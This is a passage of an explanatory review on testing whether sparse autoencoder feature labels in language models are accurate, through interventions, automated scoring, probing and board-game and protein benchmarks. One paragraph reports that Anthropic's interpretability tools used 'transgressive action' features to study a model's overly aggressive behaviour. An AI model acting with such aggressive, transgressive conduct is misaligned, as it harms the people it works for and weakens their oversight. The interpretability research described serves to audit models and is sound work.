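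A remaining alternative is that the feature tracks whether an error message is about to appear. Most of the examples come from interactive sessions where the computer's response would come next, and clamping the feature to a high value makes the model invent an error message for correct code. The call with −1 repetitions counts against this explanation, because Python treats −1 as zero repetitions, so the code runs normally and prints nothing. This evidence is weak, though, because the model might have wrongly expected an error.

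The bigger weakness is that the feature failed to fire in only one of these tests, the English sentence. All the others made the label broader, and an even broader label, such as "something odd in a program", would have passed them too. Ruling out that label would require testing the feature on code that is unusual but correct. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) uses a suitable design, pairing every faulty function with a repaired version. A feature that responds to the function's topic or style should fire on both versions, while one that responds to the bug should fire only on the faulty one.

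A feature can also score well on labelled programs without the score meaning much. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that predict whether the model is about to write a faulty program. They ran the model on short Python problems, marked each solution by whether it passed three tests, and selected the feature whose activity differed most between failures and successes. On other problems, the feature was active for 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of the solutions were wrong when it was active. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.82.

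But if about 70% of all the solutions were wrong, a detector that flagged every solution would also score 0.82. The chance that the feature is more active on a random failure than on a random success doesn't depend on the failure rate, and it was only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Tahimic and Cheng found that the feature also responds to foreign-language tokens. Their result doesn't refute the label on Claude's feature, because they studied a different model and a different concept, with a feature that fires before any code exists. But it shows why a list of errors that activate a feature is not enough to call it an error detector.

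### A feature for functions that add

The tests were better controlled for another code feature, which fires on the names of functions that perform addition. If a program defines "bar" as a function that adds two numbers, the feature fires when "bar" appears later, but it doesn't fire if "bar" multiplies them. The name is the same in both cases, so the feature must depend on what the function does, or at least on how the program defines it.

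A simpler explanation is that the feature responds to a plus sign in the definition of "bar". Templeton and colleagues tested this with two programs that both define "foo", which adds, and "goo", which multiplies. "bar" calls "foo" in one program and "goo" in the other. Each program contains exactly one plus sign, which is outside the definition of "bar". The feature fired on "bar" only when "bar" called "foo".

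This is the study's closest equivalent to the formula tests for DNA and Arabic. The program's behaviour determines whether the concept is present, so nobody has to judge it. The two programs are also almost identical, which leaves few other explanations for the difference. An SAE is unlikely to produce this result by picking up a surface pattern in the text, because the network has to compute what "bar" does before that information can appear in its activations.

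The feature was also among the ten that contributed most to the model's answer when it had to work out the output of code containing an addition function, according to an estimate of each feature's effect. (Clamping it makes the model treat multiplication as addition.)

The published examples only contrast addition with multiplication, so the label may be too broad or too narrow. Further tests could include subtraction and a function that joins two pieces of text, an operation that also uses a plus sign in Python.

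### People, countries and missing boroughs

In all the cases so far, researchers started with a feature and asked which concept it matched. The dictionary looks worse when they start with a list of concepts and look for their features.

Templeton and colleagues found features for many famous people, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, and for countries including Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland. Many of the country features respond to descriptions of the country as well as its name. The evidence for these labels is weaker than for the bridge, because it consists mainly of the examples that activate each feature most strongly.

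To measure coverage more systematically, the team gave the model a short prompt that named a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and identified the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each feature, and a person decided whether any description singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not qualify, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

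Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model could therefore recall information about places that had no feature of their own.

How often a concept appears in the training text largely explains whether it has a feature. Chemical elements that are mentioned often almost always have one, while rarely mentioned elements usually don't. The team measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group, by counting how often each name appeared as a separate word. (The count is unreliable for names with other meanings, such as "lead".) The threshold was similar in all four groups: a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features, those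 that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly below 1 in 12 million |

By this rule, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. Anthropic said in 2024 that finding a full set of features with its existing methods would take far more computing power than training the model did.

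The reconstruction can still include a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. One for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to specify New York City. This weakens the borough result as evidence that the dictionary has lost information, but the dictionary's features still don't match one to one with the concepts a person would list. Which concepts get their own feature depends partly on the dictionary's size. For example, the "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary becomes eleven narrower ones in the largest.

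The SAE and Claude were trained on very similar text, so Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a rare concept lacks a feature because Claude barely represents it or because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data. The boroughs suggest that the SAE is at least part of the problem, since Claude knows them well. In the discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the critic's co-author argued that SAEs find features of whatever data they receive. The co-author's team had trained an SAE only on chess data and found only chess features, although the language model had also had extra training on chess.

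### Labels in newer models

Researchers now have far more named features, but most of the names were generated automatically. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To evaluate the features, the team showed a language model passages that did and didn't activate a feature, and asked it for a description. The model then received only the description and a shuffled list of passages, and had to pick out those that activate the feature. No human raters took part. Rarer features did slightly better on this test, but the team cautions that the field has no agreed measure of the quality of an SAE or its features. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team also says it has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a similar collection for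 the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models.

A label can pass this kind of test and still fail on inputs the test didn't include. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested labels for Gemma 3 27B features with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The study considered features that had topic labels and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, so they had already passed a small version of the language check on the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

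In one of the later layers, the features missed 7% of English rewordings but 30% of the Serbian versions (35% in Cyrillic and 26% for the same sentences in Latin letters). For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Serbian Cyrillic, which a user could not tell from the label.

The study probably overestimates the gap between English and Serbian, because it selected features that worked in English and Russian. That selection can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts. Another feature may sometimes fire in place of the one that fails, as happened with the Arabic prefix "al-", but the study didn't check for this. It also used dictionaries of only 16,384 features and looked only at the last token of each sentence, so its miss rates may not apply to a feature like the one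 for the bridge.

Anthropic has continued to name features in its own models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, discusses "transgressive action" features in its analysis of overly aggressive behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists other names, including "unsafe/risky code patterns", "rootkit/backdoor" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic identified the features that mattered most with gradient attribution, which estimates how much the output would change if a feature were switched off. This method can show that a feature affects what the model does, but establishing whether "guilt and shame" is the right name for it would require tests like those for the code-error feature.

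Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns a whole activation directly into text, without first dividing it into features. It says that the outputs of older tools such as SAEs "don't speak for themselves". *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* warns that these descriptions may have the same weakness as feature labels, holding for the inputs that produced them but failing on others.

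## Scoring by human raters and language models

Researchers picked the bridge, code-error and DNA features by hand. Estimating how much of a whole dictionary makes sense to a person requires scoring a random sample of its features.

### The blinded rating of 2023

Bricken and colleagues had a rater score features from their one-layer model's 4,096-feature dictionary, mixed with neurons. The rater did not know which were which. They left out 168 features that never fired in a sample of 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

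The rubric covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, its specificity, and its fit with both the text that activated the unit and the tokens the unit made more likely. To cover weak activations as well as strong ones, the team divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and the rater scored each interval separately. In total, the rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

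The median feature interval scored 12, which meant the rater had a confident, specific and consistent explanation that also fitted the output. The team considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

The rater, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors. Blinding reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, because someone who has worked with many features may recognise one. Such bias is very unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 12 to 0. The score of 12 is less certain than the gap, since nobody knows whether a second rater would have given the median interval the same score.

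The scores also depend on the choice of intervals. These are equal in width, not in the number of activations they contain, like the bands in the displays of the bridge feature. The explanations fitted activations in the stronger intervals better than those in the weaker ones. If most activations are weak, a sample that reflected how often each strength occurs would therefore have scored lower.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

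Rating by hand is far too slow for a dictionary with millions of features. In the automated version, which the Gemma Scope 2 team used, an explainer language model writes a description of the feature, and a scorer language model predicts from that description alone where the feature is active in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how accurate those predictions are.

In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's value on every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true values a:

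r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true values, and 0 means no linear relationship. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to explain neurons.

Bricken and colleagues adapted automated scoring to features, using Claude both to explain each feature and to predict its activations from the explanation. For each feature, Claude predicted activations for 60 passages of nine tokens, half of them chosen to cover the feature's full range. The team then correlated the rankings of the predicted and actual activations, not the activations themselves. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons.

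The team also tested how well the same descriptions predict outputs. Given a description, Claude judged whether a token was one that the feature makes more likely or a random one. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing, although it had written the descriptions from input text alone.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features this way with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $96,000. It tried two simpler tests that would cost about $2,500 each.

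In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out those that activate the feature. EleutherAI divided each feature's activations into ten groups by strength, took five passages from each group, and added 20 random passages that did not activate the feature. The scorer saw a random mix of five passages at a time.

In fuzzing, every passage activates the feature and has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. If a feature fires only on quantities in recipes, for example, the label "recipes" would do well at detection, but a scorer relying on it couldn't tell whether the marks belong on "200 grams" or on "flour". EleutherAI marked five passages correctly and two incorrectly at each of the ten levels of strength. Its scorer recognised most of the correct marks but did very badly at rejecting the incorrect ones, possibly because the task was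 too hard.

Both tests usually report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on positive and negative examples. Guessing scores 0.5.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues extended this work in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, bases its automated score on their detection method. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, runs fuzzing with a version of the group's earlier software.

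EleutherAI also scored descriptions by how well they predict the effect of changing a feature. Some features need this kind of test, such as one that fires on various prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation but makes "she", "her" and "herself" more likely. "Promotes female pronouns" would describe it well but would fail a test that only covers where the feature fires, so a low score doesn't always mean that a feature has no meaning.

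### Scoring without a description

A low score can also result from the explainer describing the feature poorly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose avoid this problem by scoring features without descriptions. In their main test, intruder detection, an evaluator sees five short passages. Four activate the feature, and one activates only other features. The evaluator has to identify that one, and random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

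The authors took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other four passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

Language models gave similar results. Across features, human scores and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.87. People mostly found the features slightly easier to interpret than Claude did, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for a person to see.

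Paulo and Belrose then compared the human results with the usual scores based on descriptions. The correlation with the human scores was 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection. Part of fuzzing's advantage may come from the format, since intruder detection and fuzzing both highlight particular tokens, while detection shows plain text.

In a variation on the test, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If features were on-off detectors for one concept, strong and weak examples would look alike, and no rater could beat the 20% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B found the weakest kind of example among the strongest 51% of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time. So for many features, weak activations differ noticeably from strong ones, as they do for the bridge feature.

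Intruder detection measures whether a feature's examples have something recognisable in common. It doesn't test whether any particular name fits them, and it doesn't measure sensitivity.

### What a score of 0.90 can hide

A description that gives the right answer for 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones scores 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of each.

Suppose the feature fires on one token in 1,000. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it fires on 1,000, and the description matches 900 of them. The description also matches 10% of the other 999,000 tokens, which is 99,900. The feature therefore fires on only 0.9% of the 100,800 tokens the description matches.

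If the description defines the concept, this feature has a specificity of 90% but a sensitivity of under 1%. (Papers on automated scoring usually treat the description as a predictor of the feature, which swaps the two terms. They would say that the description has high recall and low precision.)

Adding a few more inactive examples won't solve the problem. A description that wrongly marks only 1% of inactive tokens as active would still have about an 82% chance of classifying 20 inactive examples correctly. But in ordinary text, only about 8% of the tokens it marks as active would be real activations.

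Testing whole passages makes the imbalance less severe. If activations were scattered at random, about 12% of 128-token passages would contain at least one. A description that correctly classified 90% of the passages with an activation and 90% of those without would then be correct for about 55% of the passages it picked out. Real activations tend to cluster, so fewer passages contain one and the 55% would be lower. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses passages of this length, with four active and four inactive ones for each feature. A description must do well on both groups to score well, but the score doesn't account for how rare the feature is.

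### Vague labels and strong examples

Most tests use random inactive examples, so a description that is too broad can easily score well. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activation, but also many uses of the word where the feature is inactive.

Suppose a simulation test contains 100 tokens and the feature is equally active on ten of them. If "stop" appears nowhere else in the text, the broad label scores a perfect 1. If it appears ten more times, half of the label's predictions are false alarms, but the label still scores 0.67.

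*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this bias with text patterns that a computer can check exactly. About half of the features it examined had nearly perfect descriptions, while the rest had descriptions that were too broad, to varying degrees.

EleutherAI suggests drawing better counterexamples from passages that activate other features with directions similar to that of the feature being scored. For the bridge feature, these might include passages about Alcatraz, which would be a much harder test than random text.

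Descriptions written only from a feature's strongest examples tend to be too narrow. EleutherAI found that they predicted activity across the feature's whole range less well than descriptions based on a random sample of activations. A test that also uses only strong examples won't reveal this problem. The "Golden Gate Bridge" label could get a nearly perfect score on such a test even if, as its critic estimated, it fits less than 10% of the feature's activations.

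OpenAI's original simulation tests mixed each neuron's five strongest passages with random ones. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a rarely active feature, such a test mostly measures whether the scorer can distinguish large activations from zero. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) reports that a rule that ignores the descriptions, predicting 1 for every token of the five strongest passages and 0 for everything else, gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons. GPT-4, using its descriptions to predict individual tokens, averaged only 0.160.

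GPT-4 wasn't told which five passages were the strongest, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. But a description that gave the general topic of those passages would get much of the same credit without specifying which words activate the neuron.

### Scores that need no description

Chen found an even simpler shortcut in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 passages that activate a feature and five that don't, all with some tokens marked. The software put an average of 1.9 marks on the active passages and 3.6 on the inactive ones. A rule that only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 across 500 features when it was given the number of marks on the inactive passages. The language models, which read the descriptions, scored 0.838.

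Knowing the number in advance helps considerably. Chen also tried a rule that had to infer it from the marks in each test. On 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. A fuzzing score of 0.84 on this data is weak evidence for a description, because a method that ignores the description can score higher.

However, the language models don't seem to have been counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, the same as guessing, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001.

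A more direct check is to give the scorer the wrong description. Chen did this for 49 features, using new passages cut at random points so that the scorer could not use a token's position as a clue. Jev, a commercial model designed to choose between fixed options, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions clearly carry information about the features, but even the better scorer's predictions were far from accurate.

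### Measuring what a feature misses

A feature's label is also a poor starting point for measuring sensitivity, because the label may be broader than the feature. Tian and colleagues instead had a language model write new passages resembling the feature's examples, without seeing a label. In early trials, the passages were less likely to activate the feature when the model was also given an automatically written label, apparently because some labels were too general.

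A feature's automated score correlated only weakly with its sensitivity (0.24 across all the features tested in a dictionary of about a million). When the researchers inspected features with low automated scores but high sensitivity, they usually found them interpretable and attributed the low scores to noise.

Most features scored well, though. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those of about a million. The method excluded 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the larger ones, so these averages don't cover them.

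Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, checked whether the features active on a sentence were still active when it was reworded. They studied TopK SAEs, which allow at most k features to be active at once, and focused on features active on 0.5% to 5% of their sample.

As they increased the dictionary size and k together, the sensitivity of these rarer features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. When they varied the two separately, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the dictionary made almost no difference. The reconstructions improved as k rose, so someone who looked only at reconstruction error would have thought the SAE was getting better.

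This happens because only the k features with the highest scores count as active. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores on a sentence are 5.00, 3.20, 1.02 and 1.01, so the third feature is active and the fourth is not. If a paraphrase lowers the third score by 0.01 and raises the fourth by 0.01, the fourth feature replaces the third, even though the third's score has hardly changed. Raising k moves the cutoff down to where more features have nearly equal scores. In Huang and colleagues' data, the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time and those furthest from it 0.6%.

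By contrast, Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries but higher when more features were active. The studies aren't directly comparable, because most of Tian and colleagues' evidence comes from much larger dictionaries in which each feature has its own threshold, so the number of active features isn't fixed. The effect of more active features may depend on how the SAE selects them.

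Paraphrasing can also make a feature look worse than it is. A feature for the word "begin" should switch off when someone rewrites the sentence with "start". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some features track wording rather than meaning, so a low score on their test doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

### Repeatable scores for whole dictionaries

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that scores for individual features are unstable. They scored about 250 features at a time from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. Between runs, they changed the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, on every measure they tried.

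The share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features is close to 1 if each feature keeps its score from run to run and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise. When only the random choice of examples changed, this share was 0.18 for detection on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. It was about zero for simulation. The ten features that scored highest at detection in one run overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

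Rewording the descriptions did little harm to detection, where the figures were 0.82 and 0.93, but the figures for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27. Van der Ben and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on fuzzing alone. But fuzzing agreed much better with human judgement in Paulo and Belrose's comparison. They gave the scorer 100 prompts for each feature, which would have averaged out some of the noise. Fuzzing may be the more meaningful measure but need more examples to produce reliable scores.

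Averages over many features are far steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's automated test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 randomly chosen features each time. The mean score was 0.839, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.004. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs are tested once each, their scores must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

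A reliable average score for a dictionary is no reason to trust the score for a particular label, because averaging reduces random error. The random error in an average of 1,000 independent scores is about 32 times smaller than the error in a single score. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the average had a standard deviation of 0.002 across runs, which is compatible with an error of about 0.06 for each feature.

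Automated scores may be too noisy to distinguish good SAEs from slightly worse ones. Chanin trained four SAEs with deliberately different settings and scored them repeatedly during training. The scores generally rose over time, as a measure of quality should. But the spread between the four SAEs was only 1.8 times the random variation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. Chanin considers choosing the best SAE from the automated score at a single checkpoint to be close to random guessing.

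The test was worse at distinguishing four SAEs that differed in just one training setting. That setting accounted for 16% of the variation in the scores. The rest came from the random starting point of the training run and from when Chanin measured the score. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), members of Anthropic's team have also observed that most SAE designs do about equally well on automated scores.

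A measure could repeat perfectly and separate every SAE but still measure the wrong thing. For example, the average number of letters in each SAE's labels would probably change little from run to run, but it would have nothing to do with whether the labels were right. Chanin makes the same point about any arbitrary but repeatable calculation.

Validating a score requires comparing it with something already known to be correct. For several other benchmarks, Chanin used artificial activations made from known true features and checked whether better SAEs got better scores. That isn't possible for automated interpretability, because artificial activations don't come with any text for a language model to describe. Chen cites studies in which SAEs for random networks, or with random directions, scored close to ordinary ones, which is another reason for caution.

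Chanin also shuffled the directions in an SAE, so that each feature fired on the same text as before but added another feature's direction to the reconstruction. On a smaller version of the test, the average score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle. For a given label, the score depends only on where the feature fires, so a label could earn a perfect score even if the feature's direction had nothing to do with the concept.

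## Comparison with concepts that people have labelled

In automated scoring, researchers start with a feature and look for a description. Researchers can instead start with a concept, take examples that people have already marked as having or lacking it, and look for a feature that separates the two groups. Templeton and colleagues did something similar with London boroughs, but a person had to judge whether each feature's description fitted. With labelled data, researchers can calculate how well a feature matches a concept. They can also measure sensitivity, because the labels cover cases where the feature is inactive.

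### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. Most probes use logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An ordinary linear probe can use the whole activation, so its success shows only that the information is somewhere in the activation. A k-sparse probe can use only k units, so with k = 1 it tests whether a single feature is enough to identify the concept.

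Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built such probes for 113 sets of labelled text, with topics ranging from basketball players to fake news. They proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model Gemma 2 9B on each text and pass the activation at the last token through an SAE.
2. Using the training examples, calculate each feature's average value on texts with the label and on texts without it. Keep the k features with the largest difference.
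3. Train logistic regression on those k values, using validation examples to choose its settings.
4. Score the probe on separate test examples.

The score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with one feature can only preserve or reverse the ranking given by that feature's value, so the AUC is effectively a score for the feature. For example, the best feature for recognising that a historical figure is male, with an AUC of 0.892, fires on references to women, so the probe reverses its ranking.

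### Some feature will always fit

The best of many thousands of features will fit almost any set of labels to some extent. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features that each fire at random on half of all texts, and the training set has five positive and five negative examples. The chance that a given feature fires on all five positive examples and none of the negative ones is 1 in 1,024, so about 128 features would separate the examples perfectly. On new texts, these features would be right only about half the time.

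More training examples make such accidents rarer, and held-out test examples expose them. Neither helps when the training and test examples share a misleading clue. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the best single feature for each dataset and asked GPT-4o to describe what activates it:

| What the labels record | AUC | Description of the best feature |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
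| An athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| A place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| A headline dates from Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |
| ChatGPT, not a person, wrote the text | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |

The first two look like real matches. The feature matched to Italy separates Italian places from others almost perfectly, so its description is probably wrong. The Obama match looks accidental or indirect.

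The ChatGPT feature mainly fires on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. This difference helped the probe because it uses only the last token. Another feature scored about 0.99 on three tasks sorting news stories into categories, but it also scored 1.000 at telling short texts from long ones. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was classifying texts by their length.

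Changing the test examples can show how narrow a match is. When the researchers translated the "living room" texts into French, the AUC of the best feature fell from 0.999 to 0.64. A feature described as being about laboratory equipment scored slightly higher, at 0.65. The "living room" feature was more active on the English phrase than on its translations into 15 other languages, and it did not fire on the French one. Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude, it seems to respond more to the English words than to their meaning.

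The study's main result is that SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on only 2.2% of datasets. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a better classifier, but it is weaker evidence about whether features match concepts. An ordinary probe can use any direction that fits the labels, while the SAE learned its directions without them, so it would be surprising if SAE probes usually did better.

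### Board games

Board games provide exact labels, because the rules determine what is on every square. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small language models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello games. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can recover the board position from its activations.

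For each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, the researchers found the feature with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

They tried several thresholds for counting a feature as active. Coverage is the average of these best scores over all the properties, so it would be 1 if every property had a feature that detected it perfectly. They also trained SAEs on networks of the same design with random weights, which had not been trained on the game.

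| | Chess coverage | Othello coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The trained networks clearly contribute something that random ones don't. But most properties have no closely matching feature, even though a linear probe can recover almost all of the information about them.

One reason is that many features respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature fires only when the knight is there, but misses the knight whenever the pawn is elsewhere. To allow for this, Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find features with a specificity of at least 95% for some property. On another 1,000 games, they counted a property as present if any of its features fired. This reconstructed the board with an F1 score of 0.85 for chess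 and 0.95 for Othello, compared with 0.01 and 0.08 for the random networks. The dictionary's features therefore capture most of the board together, but not with one feature for each piece on each square.

Averages can hide large differences between concepts. For more strategic properties of chess positions, the best features scored as follows:

| Property | Trained network | Random network | Linear probe, trained network |
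|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| The player has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| The player can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| The player has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The score of 0.96 for the queen is not strong evidence, because the random network scored 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such properties can correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. The features for check and en passant (a special pawn capture) are much better evidence. The linear probe shows that the trained network has the information for "can give check", but the trained network's best feature is hardly better than the random network's.

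The choice of labels can also inflate scores. Pieces usually start the game on the same squares, so the move number alone reveals much of an early position. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left out pieces on their starting squares. The chess model's first layer contains very little information about the board, but when they included these pieces, the reconstruction score of an SAE for that layer rose from 0.01 to 0.52.

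### Proteins

Biological databases contain labels for concepts that most people couldn't recognise. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, in which each token is an amino acid. They trained SAEs with 10,240 features on its smallest version, which has 320 neurons per layer. They compared each feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have annotated parts of proteins, such as binding sites.

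The first difficulty was that features and labelled concepts can differ in scale. One feature fires on just two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a type of region hundreds of amino acids long. It never fires elsewhere, but the feature's sensitivity per amino acid is only 0.011. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised the sensitivity to 1. They still calculated specificity per amino acid.

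InterPLM selected pairs of features and concepts with an F1 score above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins, then counted how many also scored above 0.5 on another 25,000. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept in both sets, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features matched up to 143 concepts in total, and the neurons up to 15.

The first comparison exaggerates the SAE's advantage, because the dictionary has 32 times as many units as the layer. In the dictionary, 25% of features passed, compared with 14% of neurons in the layer. But the dictionary's size can't explain the result on its own. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched any of the more complex biological concepts, though hundreds matched individual types of amino acid, which are the network's input tokens. As in chess, a random network preserves simple facts about its input,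 so only matches to less obvious concepts are strong evidence of what training produced.

The 0.5 threshold is also lenient. Three features passed it as detectors of a barrel-shaped structure in a particular family of proteins. One scored 0.998 and is specific to that family. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 but also respond to similar barrels in other proteins, so they match a broader concept than the label suggests.

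### Photographs of birds and everyday scenes

Random-network controls test whether a match depends on what the network learned. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but randomised the SAE, to find out how much of a match comes from having many features to choose from.

They trained SAEs on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The labels came from two datasets: CUB, a collection of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for the best single feature or a small group of features.

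They built each group one feature at a time. After choosing the first feature, they set aside the positive images it fired on and looked for the feature that best matched the rest, stopping when adding another no longer improved the F1 score. Suppose 100 images show a striped breast. A feature that fires on 50 of them and nothing else scores 0.67. Adding one that fires on another 30, plus five images without a striped breast, raises the score to 0.86. Groups of up to three consistently did better than single features, although both remained well below a linear probe.

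Untrained SAEs matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 features, with both image models and both sets of labels. Klotz and colleagues correct for this selection effect by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

Even a corrected match could depend on something that merely accompanies the concept. In one SAE, the four images that most strongly activated the feature best matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. To test for this, the researchers used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or a spotted breast, or a street with or without a car. Their perturbation score measures how often features matched to an added attribute switch on and features matched to a removed one switch off, minus changes in the wrong direction. After checking, they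 had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. In a blind recheck of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed, reviewers rejected about one in ten.

Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Their matching score fell clearly in both controls, and the perturbation score fell almost to zero. Three measures from earlier work did worse:

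- A score for how similar a feature's images are to each other hardly changed.
- A score based on predicting attributes from features separated the trained SAEs from the controls on COCO but not on CUB.
- A measure of whether similar images remain similar after passing through the SAE was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

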